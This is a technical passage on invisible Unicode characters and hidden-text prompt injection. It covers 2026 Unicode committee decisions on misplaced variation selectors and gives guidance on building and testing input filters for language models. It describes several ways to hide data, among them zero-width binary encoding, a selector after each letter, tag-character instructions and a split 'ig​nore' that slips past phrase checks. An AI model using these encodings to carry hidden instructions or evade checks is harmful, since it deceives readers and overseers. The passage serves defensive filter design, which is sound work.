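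According to the Unicode Consortium's *Draft Minutes of UTC Meeting 188* (2026), committee chair Peter Constable explained in July that the stated motive was Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act, which requires AI providers to mark generated content in a machine-readable way. But he added that the EU's code of practice for the act treats plain text as unable to carry embedded metadata. For free-form text above a minimum length, the code instead requires a watermark in the visible characters. SynthID-Text, for example, slightly shifts a model's choice of words in a pattern that a detector can recognize.

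Constable and Joshua Hadley had submitted a paper on the subject to the January meeting. The Unicode Consortium's *UTC #186 Agenda* (2026) lists it as L2/26-042. The Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 186* (2026) record a long discussion of fragility, security and conformance. The manifest is fragile because any filter that strips stray selectors also destroys it. Participants also noted that text with embedded metadata is structured data, much like the source of a web page.

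The argument about conformance was less one-sided. A representative of the coalition attended and argued that its use of the selectors conformed to the standard. Under version 17.0, a program that interprets characters must follow the meanings in the standard, but it doesn't have to interpret any particular sequence. That version describes a variation sequence as a pair of characters and has no explicit rule for a selector without a base character or for several selectors in a row. A reader could conclude that stray selectors had no official meaning, so giving them a private meaning didn't contradict the standard.

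The committee recommended that the Consortium's officers set up a formal liaison with the coalition, with Leonard Rosenthol as liaison officer. It also asked two members to clarify the standard. Asmus Freytag was to explain how pure plain text differs from plain text that serves as the source of a structured document, and Roozbeh Pournader was to explain which uses of variation selectors don't conform.

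This dispute affects anyone who filters text for a language model. If publishers and AI companies attached manifests to ordinary articles, long runs of variation selectors would become common in harmless text, and a filter could no longer treat them as a strong sign of hidden instructions.

### The definitions proposed in March

The committee's Properties and Algorithms Group responded with L2/26-070, a paper dated 16 March. In that paper, *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026) proposed defining a variation sequence as exactly two characters, a base and a selector. The base must be a graphic character, which includes letters, marks, digits, punctuation, symbols and spaces. It must also satisfy the limits that keep normalization from breaking the pair, and it can't itself be a variation selector.

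The last condition settles the case of several selectors in a row. When two selectors follow "A", the first pairs with the letter and the second has no base. A selector at the start of a text or after a line break also has no base. A 2020 paper in the Unicode Consortium's document register noted that using one selector as the base of another would not harm normalization but would make no sense.

The condition on normalization goes back to an early mistake in Unicode 3.2, which included a variation sequence for U+2278, the sign for "neither less than nor greater than". Davis (2002) told the committee in *Variation Sequence Problem* that this sign decomposes. NFD turns it into a simpler sign and a combining stroke, so a selector placed after the original sign now follows the stroke. Under the March definitions, normalizing to NFD would leave the selector without a valid base.

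Two selectors can still occur close together in correct text. Freytag and colleagues give the example of a Burmese letter and a vowel sign, each followed by its own selector. A program that allowed only one selector per displayed character would wrongly reject this sequence.

The paper also distinguishes assigned from unassigned variation sequences. An assigned sequence is on one of the Consortium's three lists, which cover standardized variants, emoji and Chinese characters. The letter "A" followed by U+FE00 is on none of them, so the sequence is well-formed but unassigned. Software should draw an ordinary A and nothing for the selector, because a later version of Unicode may give the pair a meaning. In April, for example, the committee approved 17 new sequences for the strokes of Chinese characters.

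### Eight criteria for a misplaced character

Freytag and colleagues went well beyond variation selectors. They proposed a category of *misplaced* default ignorables, meaning those in a context where no reasonable interpretation is possible. A character belongs to it if it meets at least one of eight criteria:

| Character | Misplaced if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Variation selector | it is outside a variation sequence | the second of two selectors after "A" |
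| Tag character | it is outside a valid emoji tag sequence | a sentence in tag characters after a full stop |
| Any default ignorable except a tag character | it repeats the character before it | two zero width joiners in a row |
| Hangul filler | it has no Hangul neighbour other than a filler | a username consisting of U+3164 alone |
| Musical "begin" or "end" control | it has no neighbour among the musical symbols that are not default ignorable | the start of a slur in an email |
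| Shorthand control | it has no neighbour in Duployan, a shorthand script | a control between two Latin letters |
| U+034F COMBINING GRAPHEME JOINER | it is not between letters or combining marks | one between a full stop and a space |
| Unassigned or deprecated default ignorable | always | U+E0200, or the old language tag U+E0001 |

The last criterion alone applies to 3,776 of the 4,174 default-ignorable code points: the 3,769 unassigned ones, six deprecated format controls and the language tag. Another 25 have no criterion of their own and fall only under the rule on repetition: the 12 bidi controls, the zero width space, both joiners, the soft hyphen, the word joiner, four mathematical operators, U+FEFF, the Mongolian vowel separator and two Khmer vowels.

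An attacker could easily get around the rule on repetition by writing a binary message with U+200B and U+200C for the digits in odd positions and U+2060 and U+2061 for those in even positions. No character would repeat the one before it, so none would be misplaced under the March definition, even in the middle of an English sentence.

The same rule would catch some correct text. When a left-to-right passage ends at the same point as the right-to-left passage containing it, the text needs two copies of U+2069 POP DIRECTIONAL ISOLATE in a row, one to close each passage. Freytag and colleagues call a repeated character "almost always misplaced" and make an exception only for tag characters. That fits badly with their editorial note that the criteria should be clear-cut and easy to test.

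A stricter rule against any two invisible characters in a row would break more legitimate text. For example, the Unicode Consortium describes placing a joiner, a non-joiner and another joiner between two letters to keep them connected without merging them into a single shape. The March criteria allow this sequence because no character appears twice in a row.

### A visible box instead of nothing

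Under the proposed remedy, a conformant program should draw each misplaced character as the box or other placeholder it uses for a missing glyph, rather than interpret or ignore it. A 40-letter instruction written in tag characters after a full stop in an email would then appear as 40 boxes.

This reverses the usual fallback for default ignorables, which is to display nothing. Freytag and colleagues kept that fallback for characters in their proper contexts, so an old phone would still draw nothing for a shorthand control in shorthand text. They argued that misplaced characters can hide information from users, and named spoofing and "cross-prompt injection attacks" as dangers. Cross-prompt injection is another name for indirect prompt injection, so attacks on language models were part of the case for changing the standard.

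Software developers had disagreed about this before. In *Better handling variation selectors*, a thread on the mailing list for the widely used text-layout library HarfBuzz, one participant wanted surplus selectors to become visible and thought even a box was better than hiding them. Another replied that they should be hidden by default because they are default ignorable, and that a stray selector is no more of an error than a selector in an unregistered pair.

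That second point exposes a gap in the March proposal. The proposal would show a box for a selector that follows another selector, but not for one that follows an ordinary letter, because that pair is merely unassigned. An attacker could therefore put one selector after each visible letter and space. Each selector can encode one byte, so an email of 500 visible characters could carry 500 hidden bytes without showing a box. Drawing boxes for unassigned pairs would close the gap, but older software would then show boxes in text that uses new variation sequences.

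The proposal protects future variation sequences in this way but not future format characters. If older software drew a box for every unassigned code point, as the eighth criterion implies, the reserved ranges would lose their purpose. The security argument is strong, since nobody has a legitimate use for these code points today, but years later ordinary readers would see boxes in place of new format characters.

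A browser might also draw a box in correct text. Browsers often have to switch fonts in the middle of a line, and one that handled a character and its combining marks separately might process a valid selector without its base. The Unicode Consortium's *Variation Sequences* advises choosing a font for the character and its marks as a unit.

Boxes also help only when a person looks at the text, not when an agent passes a web page straight to a model.

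### What the committee adopted in April

The committee discussed a revised version of the paper, L2/26-070R, at its meeting of 21 to 23 April. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 187* (2026), Markus Scherer explained that earlier drafts had a broader scope and stronger, more specific language, but the Properties and Algorithms Group could not reach consensus on them because many problematic edge cases came up.

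Mark Davis thought the recommendation to make misplaced variation selectors visible should be stronger, and that the committee should receive further recommendations on tag characters. Constable replied that the discussion had begun with an attempt to store metadata in variation selectors and a misunderstanding about whether that was conformant. He considered misplaced invisible characters in general a separate security issue. When Davis called that issue highly important, Constable agreed but said it was also more complicated.

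Both had a point. Tag characters were already a documented way to attack language models, and a rule for them would be simpler than most because their only current use is in emoji sequences. But as the March criteria show, it is hard to write a single definition for all default ignorables, because it has to work for nested Arabic quotations, Korean textbooks and characters that don't exist yet.

The April decision, 187-C42, adopted formal definitions of variation selector, variation base and variation sequence, along with the types of variation sequence. It also called for updated guidance on the abuse of default ignorables in general and variation selectors in particular. The March recommendation had included a definition of a misplaced default ignorable, which the April decision does not mention. In the instruction to the editor, "any new behavior" concerned all misplaced default ignorables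 in March, but only misplaced variation selectors in April.

One objection in the public comments was that L2/26-070 restricted the shorthand controls too much. The sixth criterion requires a Duployan neighbour, so it would have classed a control between a space and a digit as misplaced. Scherer presented the objection later in the meeting, and the committee took no action, probably because the narrower decision no longer depended on that criterion.

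### The July decision and version 18.0

A comment on the draft of Unicode 18.0 led to a firmer rule at the July meeting. Decision 188-C19 adds notes to the standard on misplaced variation selectors and unassigned variation sequences. A program that interprets either in a way the standard doesn't sanction is not conformant. This covers both a run of selectors that holds a manifest and a message with one selector after each letter. The second kind of message remains invisible, but a program that decodes it can no longer claim to follow the standard.

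Pournader reported that some users of the C2PA specifications wanted to watermark plain text even where EU law doesn't require it. Constable answered that some watermarking techniques can also be used to attack software, particularly language models, so software makers might remove the marks as a security risk. He noted that C2PA's own specifications acknowledge that provenance metadata can be removed. He had also raised the matter with the chair of the ISO subcommittee for character sets, because another standards body might otherwise approve the misuse.

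At the same meeting, the committee made a smaller change to the rule for the zero width non-joiner. *Unicode Security Mechanisms* allows this character in identifiers between two Arabic letters that would otherwise connect. Until then, vowel marks and similar characters could stand on either side of it, so some identifiers had two spellings that might look the same. Decision 188-C30 allows these marks only before the non-joiner. The committee also asked for the core standard to recommend putting marks before joiners in Arabic and similar scripts.

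The Unicode Consortium published the core text of version 18.0 on 16 September 2026. The relevant decisions for that version affect three places:

| Section | Change ordered for version 18.0 |
|---|---|
| 3.6 | Definitions of variation sequences and their parts, with the notes on non-conformant interpretation |
| 5.20 | Updated guidance on security and the abuse of default ignorables |
| 23.4 | A revised description of variation selectors, including any new behaviour for misplaced ones |

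The Unicode Consortium's *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0*, the notes for reviewers of the draft, lists the same three sections and says that the earlier wording on conformance was not completely clear. The summary of conformance changes in its *Unicode® 18.0.0 (DRAFT)* (2026) mentions only variation selectors and variation sequences. The eight criteria of March should therefore be cited as a proposal, not as a rule of Unicode 18.0. Anyone looking up the new rules should also check the version, because Section 3.6.2 in 17.0 is about grapheme clusters, the groups of code points that a reader sees as one character.

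The July rule applies to programs that interpret text. It doesn't make the text itself invalid, so a conforming library still accepts a string full of stray variation selectors. The rule also doesn't stop attackers, who have no reason to care about conformance. It helps developers because they can delete or flag stray variation selectors without breaking a use that the standard permits.

Tag characters and zero-width characters have no equivalent rule yet. Scherer told the July meeting that more language was planned for tag characters and for default ignorables generally, but under that agenda item the committee assigned work only on variation selectors. Its next meeting, number 189, was scheduled for 26 to 28 October, after the release of version 18.0. Since the Consortium normally publishes one version a year, a broader rule is unlikely to enter the standard before version 19.0 in 2027.

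## Writing the filter: what to remove, keep and flag

A filter's rule for invisible characters should depend on the kind of text it is processing. Tool names never need these characters, but Persian emails do, and a programmer reviewing code needs to see where they are. The filter's other steps can be almost the same for all three.

### The order of the steps

1. Decode every escape and entity that the application would otherwise decode later.
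2. Inspect the resulting code points, before any normalization.
3. Apply the rule for this kind of text, which keeps, deletes, replaces or rejects each suspicious character.
4. Normalize to NFC.
5. Check the result again with the same rule, and search it for any forbidden phrases.
6. Pass on exactly the string that passed the check.

The filter should decode escapes first because `&#8203;` in HTML, `\u200b` in JSON and `%E2%80%8B` in a web address are visible text until a program turns them into a zero width space. Attackers can also nest escapes, so that `&amp;#8203;` becomes `&#8203;` after one round of HTML decoding and an invisible character after two. The filter should decode as many times as the rest of the application does and no more, because an extra round would corrupt a tutorial on HTML. An escape that no program decodes reaches the model as text that a person can also read.

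The filter strips invisible characters before normalizing because they block composition. If it normalizes first, the "café" with a joiner between its e and the accent keeps all six code points, and stripping then leaves five, which don't match "café" in NFC.

The filter needs the second check partly because deleting one character changes the context of its neighbours. Suppose a text contains a letter, U+034F COMBINING GRAPHEME JOINER, a stray variation selector and a full stop, in that order. A rule that keeps U+034F between letters or combining marks will keep it on the first pass, because the selector counts as a combining mark. After the filter deletes the selector, U+034F stands before a full stop, where it has no effect.

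Normalization can also produce characters that an earlier check was meant to catch. Even NFC turns U+037E GREEK QUESTION MARK into an ordinary semicolon and U+1FEF GREEK VARIA into a backtick, both of which have special meanings in many programming languages. NFKC converts many more characters, including the fullwidth full stop and slash, which become the ASCII characters used in file paths. According to *Unicode issues*, attackers used fullwidth and halfwidth characters to get past security checks in 2007. The Unicode Consortium warns more generally that a "security watchdog" may screen for prohibited text but miss an alternative form, which a later module then treats as the prohibited text.

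If the second check finds anything, the filter should reject the text instead of cleaning it again. Ordinary writing will almost never fail this check.

If an employee has to approve a document before an agent uses it, the application should show the employee the same filtered string that the model receives. It should also filter text from every source, including retrieved documents and tool output. Schwarz adds caches to that list, because an application can reuse untrusted text from a cache without checking it again. Storing the filter's version number with each cached text lets the application recheck old entries after a filter update.

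### Machine fields: nothing invisible

Tool names, JSON keys, commands and file paths should contain no default-ignorable (DI) characters. This policy is the easiest to get right because the filter can check for every character with the property, without testing context. It also does little harm, because these strings rarely depend on a joiner.

The filter can either reject such a field or delete the default-ignorable characters from it. The Unicode Consortium accepts both approaches for identifiers. *Unicode Source Code Handling* (Leroy and Davis, 2024) recommends that case-insensitive programming languages ignore these characters in comparisons, but that case-sensitive ones do not.

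Most tool names are case-sensitive, so by that advice "send_email" with a zero width space in it is a different name from "send_email". Rejecting the name is safer than deleting the space, which would silently turn one name into the other and could send a call to the wrong tool. Deletion makes more sense for a short value that a person has pasted, such as an order number, because the invisible character is probably an accident and an error message would confuse them.

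A stricter filter can list what it allows instead of what it forbids. Davis and Suignard (2025), who edited an earlier version of *Unicode Security Mechanisms*, give a formula for this:

C′ = (C ∩ Allowed) ∪ Exceptions

C is the set of characters that the field's syntax accepts, Allowed is the set that the security profile permits, and Exceptions are characters the developer adds back, such as a hyphen. Besides default-ignorable characters, the profile excludes private-use characters, unassigned code points, nearly all control codes and U+2800 BRAILLE PATTERN BLANK. It also excludes scripts in limited use, which matters for people's names but hardly for tool names. A developer who chooses all the names can go further and allow only ASCII letters, digits and underscores.

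The policy covers the names of a tool's arguments but not always their values. For example, the body of an email is general text even inside a JSON object.

### General text: keep what has a function

Deleting every DI character from general text would damage correct writing. The Persian word for "a letter" would lose its non-joiner and become "the names of", so a model asked to translate it would translate the wrong word. The family emoji made of a man, a woman and a girl would lose its two joiners and appear as three separate people.

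A service that handles only English might accept this, since it would lose little beyond some emoji. Any other service should keep an invisible character where the context justifies it:

| Character | Keep it if |
|---|---|
| Variation selector | it directly follows a base character and the pair is on one of the Consortium's three lists |
| Zero width non-joiner | it stands where a cursive or Indic script uses it |
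| Zero width joiner | the same, or it belongs to a listed emoji sequence |
| Tag character | it belongs to the flag of England, Scotland or Wales |
| Paired bidi control | its partner is in the same paragraph, with visible text between them |
| Single direction mark | the paragraph contains right-to-left letters |
| U+200B ZERO WIDTH SPACE | it stands between letters of a script written without spaces, such as Thai or Khmer |
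| U+034F COMBINING GRAPHEME JOINER | it stands between letters or combining marks |
| Hangul filler | it is next to a Hangul character that is not a filler |
| Mongolian vowel separator | it stands between Mongolian letters |
| Musical or shorthand control | it is next to a visible symbol of its own system |
| Any other default ignorable | never |

The rows for U+034F, fillers, music and shorthand follow the criteria for misplaced characters that Freytag and colleagues proposed in March 2026. The last row includes the soft hyphen and the word joiner, which also appear in correct text. They affect only where lines break, so the model doesn't need them. If the application writes edited text back to a document, it should work from the stored original where it can.

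#### Variation selectors

The filter should check that each pair of a character and a variation selector is on a list of assigned pairs, because an attacker could otherwise hide data by putting a selector after every letter. Freytag and colleagues want display software to tolerate unassigned pairs, but in a filter, letting hidden data through does more harm than losing a variant.

The lists of variation sequences grow over time. The Unicode Consortium counted 27 new sequences in the beta of version 18.0, including 10 for mathematical signs and a script letter z. A filter with older lists would delete the selectors in those sequences but keep the base characters, so the reader would lose a detail of shape but no content.

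Even listed pairs can hide some data. Each of the ten digits can be followed by U+FE0E, which selects the plain text version and usually changes nothing visible. An attacker could encode a 1 bit as a digit with this selector and a 0 bit as a digit without it. A 40-digit number could then hide five bytes, and a spreadsheet with 10,000 digits could hide 1,250. The filter can delete U+FE0E after digits.

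#### Joiners

The rules that Davis and Suignard give for joiners in identifiers are a good start. Their main pattern for the non-joiner (ZWNJ) is:

LJ T* ZWNJ T* RJ

LJ is a letter that can connect to the one after it, RJ is a letter that can connect to the one before it, and T* means any number of characters that don't affect cursive joining. In the Persian example, heh is the LJ and alef is the RJ. The Unicode Consortium counts all nonspacing marks and most format characters as transparent to joining, so T includes variation selectors and tag characters. The filter has to test each invisible character separately, because approving the whole match would let through a hidden message next to a legitimate non-joiner.

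The identifier rules are also too narrow for general text. Davis and Suignard deliberately leave out teaching materials, which may put a joiner beside a single Arabic letter to show its connected form. They also say that advanced software can allow a joiner before a virama. Common Bengali loan words, such as the one for "rally", require this sequence. A text filter should accept both uses.

The rules allow joiners in more Tamil sequences than necessary. Tamil needs a joiner in only one case, so most of the allowed sequences look the same without it. A filter for a service with many Tamil users could add a stricter rule for that script.

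For emoji, a list of known sequences is safer than a pattern such as "emoji, joiner, emoji". Two emoji that no font combines look the same with or without a joiner between them, so each such pair could carry a hidden bit. A list will miss the newest sequences until it is updated, and their emoji will appear as separate pictures.

#### Bidi controls and flags

The Unicode Consortium warns that cutting and pasting often separates paired bidi controls, so an unmatched one is more likely to be an accident than an attack. Retrieval systems can also separate them when splitting documents into chunks, so the filter should run on the whole document first. If it still finds an unmatched opener, the filter can delete the opener or add the missing closer at the end of the paragraph. Leroy and Davis use the second method when they calculate how to display code, counting the unmatched openers and inserting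 that many closers.

Checking only that the controls are balanced is not enough. U+2066 followed immediately by U+2069 is a balanced pair with nothing inside it, and so is U+2067 followed by U+2069. An attacker could use these two pairs as 0 and 1 to encode a whole message, so the table requires visible text between the opening and closing controls. A low limit on nesting, perhaps three levels, prevents the same trick with nested pairs.

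The filter should delete the two overrides, U+202D and U+202E, and flag the text, even when they are balanced. Modern text seldom needs them, and they force every character in a stretch to run in one direction, so a person can see letters in the opposite order from the one the model receives.

Flags are the easiest case because the filter only has to compare each run of tag characters with three fixed strings, and it can treat any other run as hidden text. England's flag, for example, consists of a black flag, five tag letters spelling "gbeng" and a cancel tag.

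### Code and configuration: make it visible

A code reviewer may need to know that an invisible character is present. Leroy and Davis give a C++ statement that appears to print "encountered 0 errors" when there are none. It actually does the reverse, but a right-to-left mark inside a string that looks empty rearranges the line on the screen. If a filter deleted the mark, a model reviewing the code could still find the wrong logic, but it could not report that someone had disguised it.

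The filter should replace the invisible character with a visible escape. Inside a string literal, it can often use the language's own notation, such as `\u200F`, which leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. Elsewhere in the code there may be no equivalent, so it is better to use a neutral mark such as `[U+200F]` and add a note to explain the mark to the model. Rejecting a configuration file is usually simpler, because its author can remove the character and resubmit the file.

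Leroy and Davis point out that escapes can mislead human readers. They show an Arabic string that means "YouTube is a subsidiary of Google" but appears to say the opposite when escapes replace its bidi controls. They prefer an editor that keeps the controls, with their normal effect, and draws small marks over them. That works on a screen, but a model receives only a sequence of characters, so a filter has to use escapes.

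Escapes also preserve hidden messages. A run of 40 tag letters becomes 40 code point numbers, which a capable model can decode just as it could the original. The filter should escape isolated characters and either refuse long runs or replace each one with a note such as "40 invisible characters removed".

Code should also skip step 4. Leroy and Davis advise against programming languages silently normalizing string literals, and the same caution applies to a filter. A test for a search function might contain both spellings of é on purpose, and NFC would make them identical.

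A filter for code should also escape U+2028 LINE SEPARATOR, U+2029 PARAGRAPH SEPARATOR and the control code U+0085 NEXT LINE. U+2028 is white space and is not default ignorable. In another example from Leroy and Davis, it stands between a comment and a safety check in a C program. An editor may show two lines, but the compiler treats everything as one comment, so the check never runs.

### Deleting, replacing or rejecting

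Security specialists have long distrusted silent deletion. In *Feedback related to taking security considerations into account in informative statements*, Sivonen (2018) objected to a passage in the Unicode Standard that allowed software to filter out invalid pieces of encoded text. He considered this more dangerous than signalling an error or inserting a marker such as U+FFFD REPLACEMENT CHARACTER. A draft quoted in IETF's *New Version Notification for draft-bray-unichars-06.txt* likewise lists two reasonable ways to handle problematic code points: rejecting the text or replacing the code points with placeholders.

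The danger is that deletion joins the pieces on either side. In an example from Sivonen, in *Request to Retract Consensus 151-C19 and Action Item 151-A134*, a web page contains the tag `<script>` with an invalid byte in the middle of the word. A check for script tags finds none, a later program drops the byte, and the page now contains a working one. A zero width space inside a forbidden phrase can have the same effect:

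| Action | "ig", U+200B, "nore" becomes | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | ignore | the model receives the word that a reader sees | the word appears after an earlier check has missed it |
| Replace | ig�nore | the pieces stay apart and the evidence stays visible | a search misses the word, but a model may still understand it |
| Reject | no text | nothing ambiguous gets through | one stray character can block a harmless document |

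These warnings apply less strongly to default-ignorable characters than to invalid bytes. A zero width space is valid text that a reader can't see, so deleting it gives the model the same text the reader sees. For general text, deletion is the best choice as long as the filter searches for forbidden phrases afterwards.

Replacement with U+FFFD suits characters whose meaning the filter can't determine, such as private-use characters, because they may have been visible to a reader. It works poorly for stray joiners and selectors because it would put question marks throughout otherwise readable text. Replacing a character with an ordinary space is worse than using U+FFFD or deleting it, because the space splits the word and doesn't show that anything was removed.

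Rejection works best when the sender can correct the input, as with a tool registration or a configuration file. Few people who email an automated assistant will see its error message. If the filter rejected any text containing a default-ignorable character, a hostile commenter could also make a web page unreadable to the assistant by adding one zero width space.

Some findings justify rejecting a whole document, even in general text. A tag character outside a flag emoji, or a run of ten variation selectors, has almost no innocent explanation. The filter could delete the hidden message and continue, but the sender may also have put instructions in the visible text. It is more cautious to hold the document for review or process it without access to tools.

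For weaker signs, a log entry is enough. It should record the source of the text and the code points the filter removed, with their number and positions. It should write them as escapes, because someone may later ask a model to summarize the log.

The filter can search for forbidden phrases in a folded copy of the text, as long as the model receives the filtered text and not the copy. The documentation of translit, a library for cleaning and transliterating text, makes the same distinction. Its recipe for matching also replaces letters that resemble Latin ones, which exposes a fake "paypal" written with Cyrillic letters but turns the Russian name for Moscow into "mocĸвa". A model given this version would have to infer the original word.

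### What to add beyond the property

The DI property leaves out several kinds of character that a filter should still handle.

**Control codes.** General text needs the tab, the line feed and the carriage return. The filter can convert other line breaks to a line feed and replace the remaining control codes. The escape character, U+001B, needs more care because it introduces a sequence of ordinary ASCII characters. For example, a program might output U+001B followed by `[31m` to turn terminal text red. The filter should remove the complete sequence, because removing only U+001B would leave `[31m` in the text.

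A filter can sensibly replace **private-use characters** with U+FFFD in general text. Rejecting them would cause trouble on the web, where many sites use them for icons such as a shopping basket or a magnifying glass.

**Noncharacters and surrogates.** The Unicode Consortium recommends replacing noncharacters with U+FFFD instead of deleting them. Unpaired surrogates are invalid and should also be replaced with U+FFFD. They can occur in JavaScript and Python strings, sometimes because a program has split an emoji's surrogate pair.

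**Blank symbols and unusual spaces.** U+2800 BRAILLE PATTERN BLANK is legitimate next to other braille characters but suspicious elsewhere. In general text, the filter can replace fixed-width spaces with ordinary ones so that the choice of space can't encode data. In code, it should preserve the number of spaces because indentation may carry meaning.

The filter should not add every unassigned code point to this list. A filter with Unicode 17.0 tables would treat every character added in 18.0 as unassigned, including all of Seal, a historical Chinese script. Outside the default-ignorable ranges, an unsupported code point normally shows as a box, so it is poorly suited to hiding a message.

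### The filter in pseudocode

In this outline, EXTRA stands for the additions just described, and `context_allows` applies the table for general text.

```
prepare(text, policy):
    text = decode(text)
    text = apply_rule(text, policy)
    if policy is not CODE:
        text = NFC(text)
    if apply_rule(text, policy) != text:
        reject
    if fold(text) contains a forbidden phrase:
        reject
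    return text

apply_rule(text, policy):
    result = empty string
    for each code point c in text:
        if c is not default ignorable and c is not in EXTRA:
            add c to result
        else if policy is MACHINE:
            reject
        else if policy is CODE:
            add visible_escape(c) to result
        else if context_allows(c, text):
            add c to result
        else if c is default ignorable:
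            record c in the log, add nothing
        else:
            add U+FFFD to result
    return result
```

The caller chooses the policy from the origin and purpose of the text. It should never base the choice on the text's contents, such as a label identifying the text as source code. The function returns the string it has just checked, so the application doesn't need the original.

A harmless string shows how the policies differ. It contains the Persian word for "a letter", the family emoji, a red heart and the word "payment" with a stray zero width space after "pay", separated by ordinary spaces. The heart is U+2764 followed by U+FE0F. These are the numbers of code points before and after filtering, with a variant of the machine policy that deletes instead of rejecting:

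| Part | Original | Machine field | General text | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian word with a non-joiner | 7 | 6 | 7 | 12 |
| Family emoji with two joiners | 5 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Red heart with a variation selector | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| "payment" with a zero width space | 8 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Three ordinary spaces | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total code points** | **25** | **20** | **24** | **50** |
| Default ignorables left | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
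| UTF-8 bytes | 52 | 37 | 49 | 67 |

The machine policy removes all five invisible characters, so the Persian word changes meaning, the family emoji splits into separate emoji and the heart emoji may appear black. The policy's pseudocode would instead reject the string at the non-joiner. The general policy deletes only the zero width space, because no rule allows one between Latin letters. The code policy replaces each invisible character with a six-character escape such as `\u200C`, which doubles the number of code points in the string but keeps all the information. NFC changes nothing under either policy that uses it.

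### Traps in common languages

**Python's standard `re` module does not support Unicode property classes**, so a pattern with `\p{...}` causes an error. The separate `regex` package supports them, or a developer can build a set of code points from the Consortium's data file. The standard `unicodedata` module gives a character's general category but not its DI property. The built-in `isprintable` test is no substitute, because it accepts all the variation selectors and Hangul fillers but rejects the joiners that Persian needs.

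**JavaScript needs the `u` flag.** The pattern `/\p{DI}/gu` matches every default-ignorable code point that the JavaScript engine supports. Without the `u`, it matches the literal text "p{DI}" instead, so the filter removes no default-ignorable code points and gives no error. Without the `g`, a replacement stops after the first match. The newer `v` flag also makes `\p{DI}` work.

**Four-digit ranges stop at U+FFFF.** Of the 4,174 default-ignorable code points, 4,108 lie above U+FFFF, including all the tag characters and 240 of the 260 variation selectors. A filter built from ranges such as `\u200B-\u200F` can therefore cover at most the other 66.

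Python, and JavaScript without the `u` flag, read the five-digit escape `\uE0000` as U+E000 followed by the digit 0. The character class `[\uE0000-\uE007F]`, which appears to cover the tag characters, therefore contains a range from the digit 0 to U+E007. That range includes every ASCII letter, so the filter would delete most of the text and, at least in Python, leave the tag characters in place. The correct escapes for U+E0000 are `\U000E0000` in Python and `\u{E0000}` with the `u` flag in JavaScript.

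**Some libraries offer only part of the property.** Go's standard library includes Other_Default_Ignorable_Code_Point but not the full Default_Ignorable_Code_Point property. ICU4X, a Unicode Consortium library, has a function that provides the complete set for Rust programs.

**Library data lag behind the standard.** The Unicode Consortium notes that implementations "are not updated instantly" when a new version appears. The delay has little effect on the DI property because it includes reserved ranges, but it matters more for emoji sequences, variation sequences and NFC, which depend on data for individual characters.

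Two parts of one application may also use different Unicode versions. A website might check a message with the browser's tables and again with older ones on the server, so the server deletes a character the browser accepted. The Unicode version is available as `unicodedata.unidata_version` in Python and `process.versions.unicode` in Node.js. The most reliable approach is to generate all the filter's tables from one release of the Consortium's files, ship them with the filter and record the version in its log.

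## Testing a sanitizer, and what published ones miss

A developer can test a sanitizer against every assigned default-ignorable (DI) character in seconds, because there are only 405 of them and the list is public. Few published sanitizers seem to have been tested this way. Judging by their code or documentation, eleven of these sanitizers each remove at most about a third of the 405 characters, and about half of the eleven remove less than 5%.

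### One case for each character

A test program builds its cases by reading the DI property from DerivedCoreProperties.txt and discarding unassigned code points (general category Cn). With Unicode 18.0, this should leave 405 code points. Any other number means the program has a different version of the data or has misread the file.

Each test case inserts one of the 405 characters into the same short text, between a full stop and a space. None of them has a function there, so even a filter that judges context should remove or flag them all. If the cases put the characters between two Latin letters instead, the rules for general text would correctly keep U+034F COMBINING GRAPHEME JOINER, and a perfect filter would score only 404.

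```
covered = 0
for each assigned default-ignorable code point c:
    result = sanitize("Done." + c + " Next.")
    if result is flagged or contains no default ignorable:
        covered = covered + 1
coverage = covered / 405
```

The condition checks the output for any DI character, not only for `c`. Otherwise NFKC would score two points for turning the Hangul fillers U+3164 and U+FFA0 into U+1160, which is just as invisible. The same text without `c` is a control that should come back unchanged and unflagged, since a scanner that flags everything would also score 405.

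The total can mislead because a filter that removed only variation selectors would catch 64% of the code points and still let through every zero-width character and every tag character. It is better to report the total with separate results for the 260 variation selectors, the 97 tag characters and the other 48.

The 3,769 reserved code points can go through the same loop, but they need their own score. A team may keep them to avoid losing a future format character, and that choice shouldn't affect the main score. Characters that aren't default-ignorable, such as U+2800 BRAILLE PATTERN BLANK and the control codes, need a few separate test cases.

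A filter that covers 403 of the 405 characters can still pass a complete message, because an attacker can write in binary with the remaining two. Coverage therefore doesn't measure risk, and the score is useful mainly for finding which ranges the filter misses.

### Text the filter should leave alone

A filter can easily score high by deleting too much. One that removes all format characters (Cf) and all nonspacing marks (Mn) covers 401 of the 405 code points and misses only the Hangul fillers, but it also damages Hindi and Arabic text.

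The second half of the test is therefore a set of correct texts in several languages. The developer knows what each should look like afterwards, and counts how many the filter damages. A first set for a general-text filter might contain these:

| Sample | What damage looks like |
|---|---|
| Persian word with a non-joiner | it becomes a different word, or a misspelling |
| "Sri Lanka" in Sinhala | the first word has the wrong shape |
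| Khmer sentence with zero width spaces | lines break in the wrong places |
| Quran verse ending in U+06DD | the visible verse mark disappears |
| Biblical spelling of Jerusalem with U+034F | two vowel points change places |
| Japanese name with a variation selector | the family's form of the character is lost |
| Family emoji, red heart, flag of Wales | separate people, a black heart, a plain black flag |
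| Rare Chinese character above U+FFFF | the character disappears |
| Python code with line breaks and indentation | the program no longer runs |

The Unicode Consortium's lists of variation sequences and emoji sequences can supply many more test cases. Since the filter applies NFC, the test should compare the filter's output with the NFC form of the input. Otherwise it will count every é stored as an e plus a combining accent as damage.

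Handmade samples show which functions break, but measuring how often they break also requires ordinary documents in each language the service handles. The developer should report the share of documents changed for each language, because an overall average would hide the damage if a filter broke half the Persian documents and Persian made up only 1% of the collection.

A test set that resembles the developer's own data can miss false positives completely. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested a scanner that checks product descriptions before a shopping agent reads them. It wrongly blocked none of 1,000 ordinary shopping carts. But it wrongly blocked six (12%) of 50 deliberately varied samples, which included text in four languages other than English, developer documentation and emoji-heavy reviews. Two of the six errors came from a rule for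 Hebrew, two from code that mentioned payments and two from numbered steps in tutorials. None involved invisible characters, but a filter for those characters can fail in the same way.

### Order of steps and a second pass

Cases with a single character can't reveal steps in the wrong order. A few longer inputs can:

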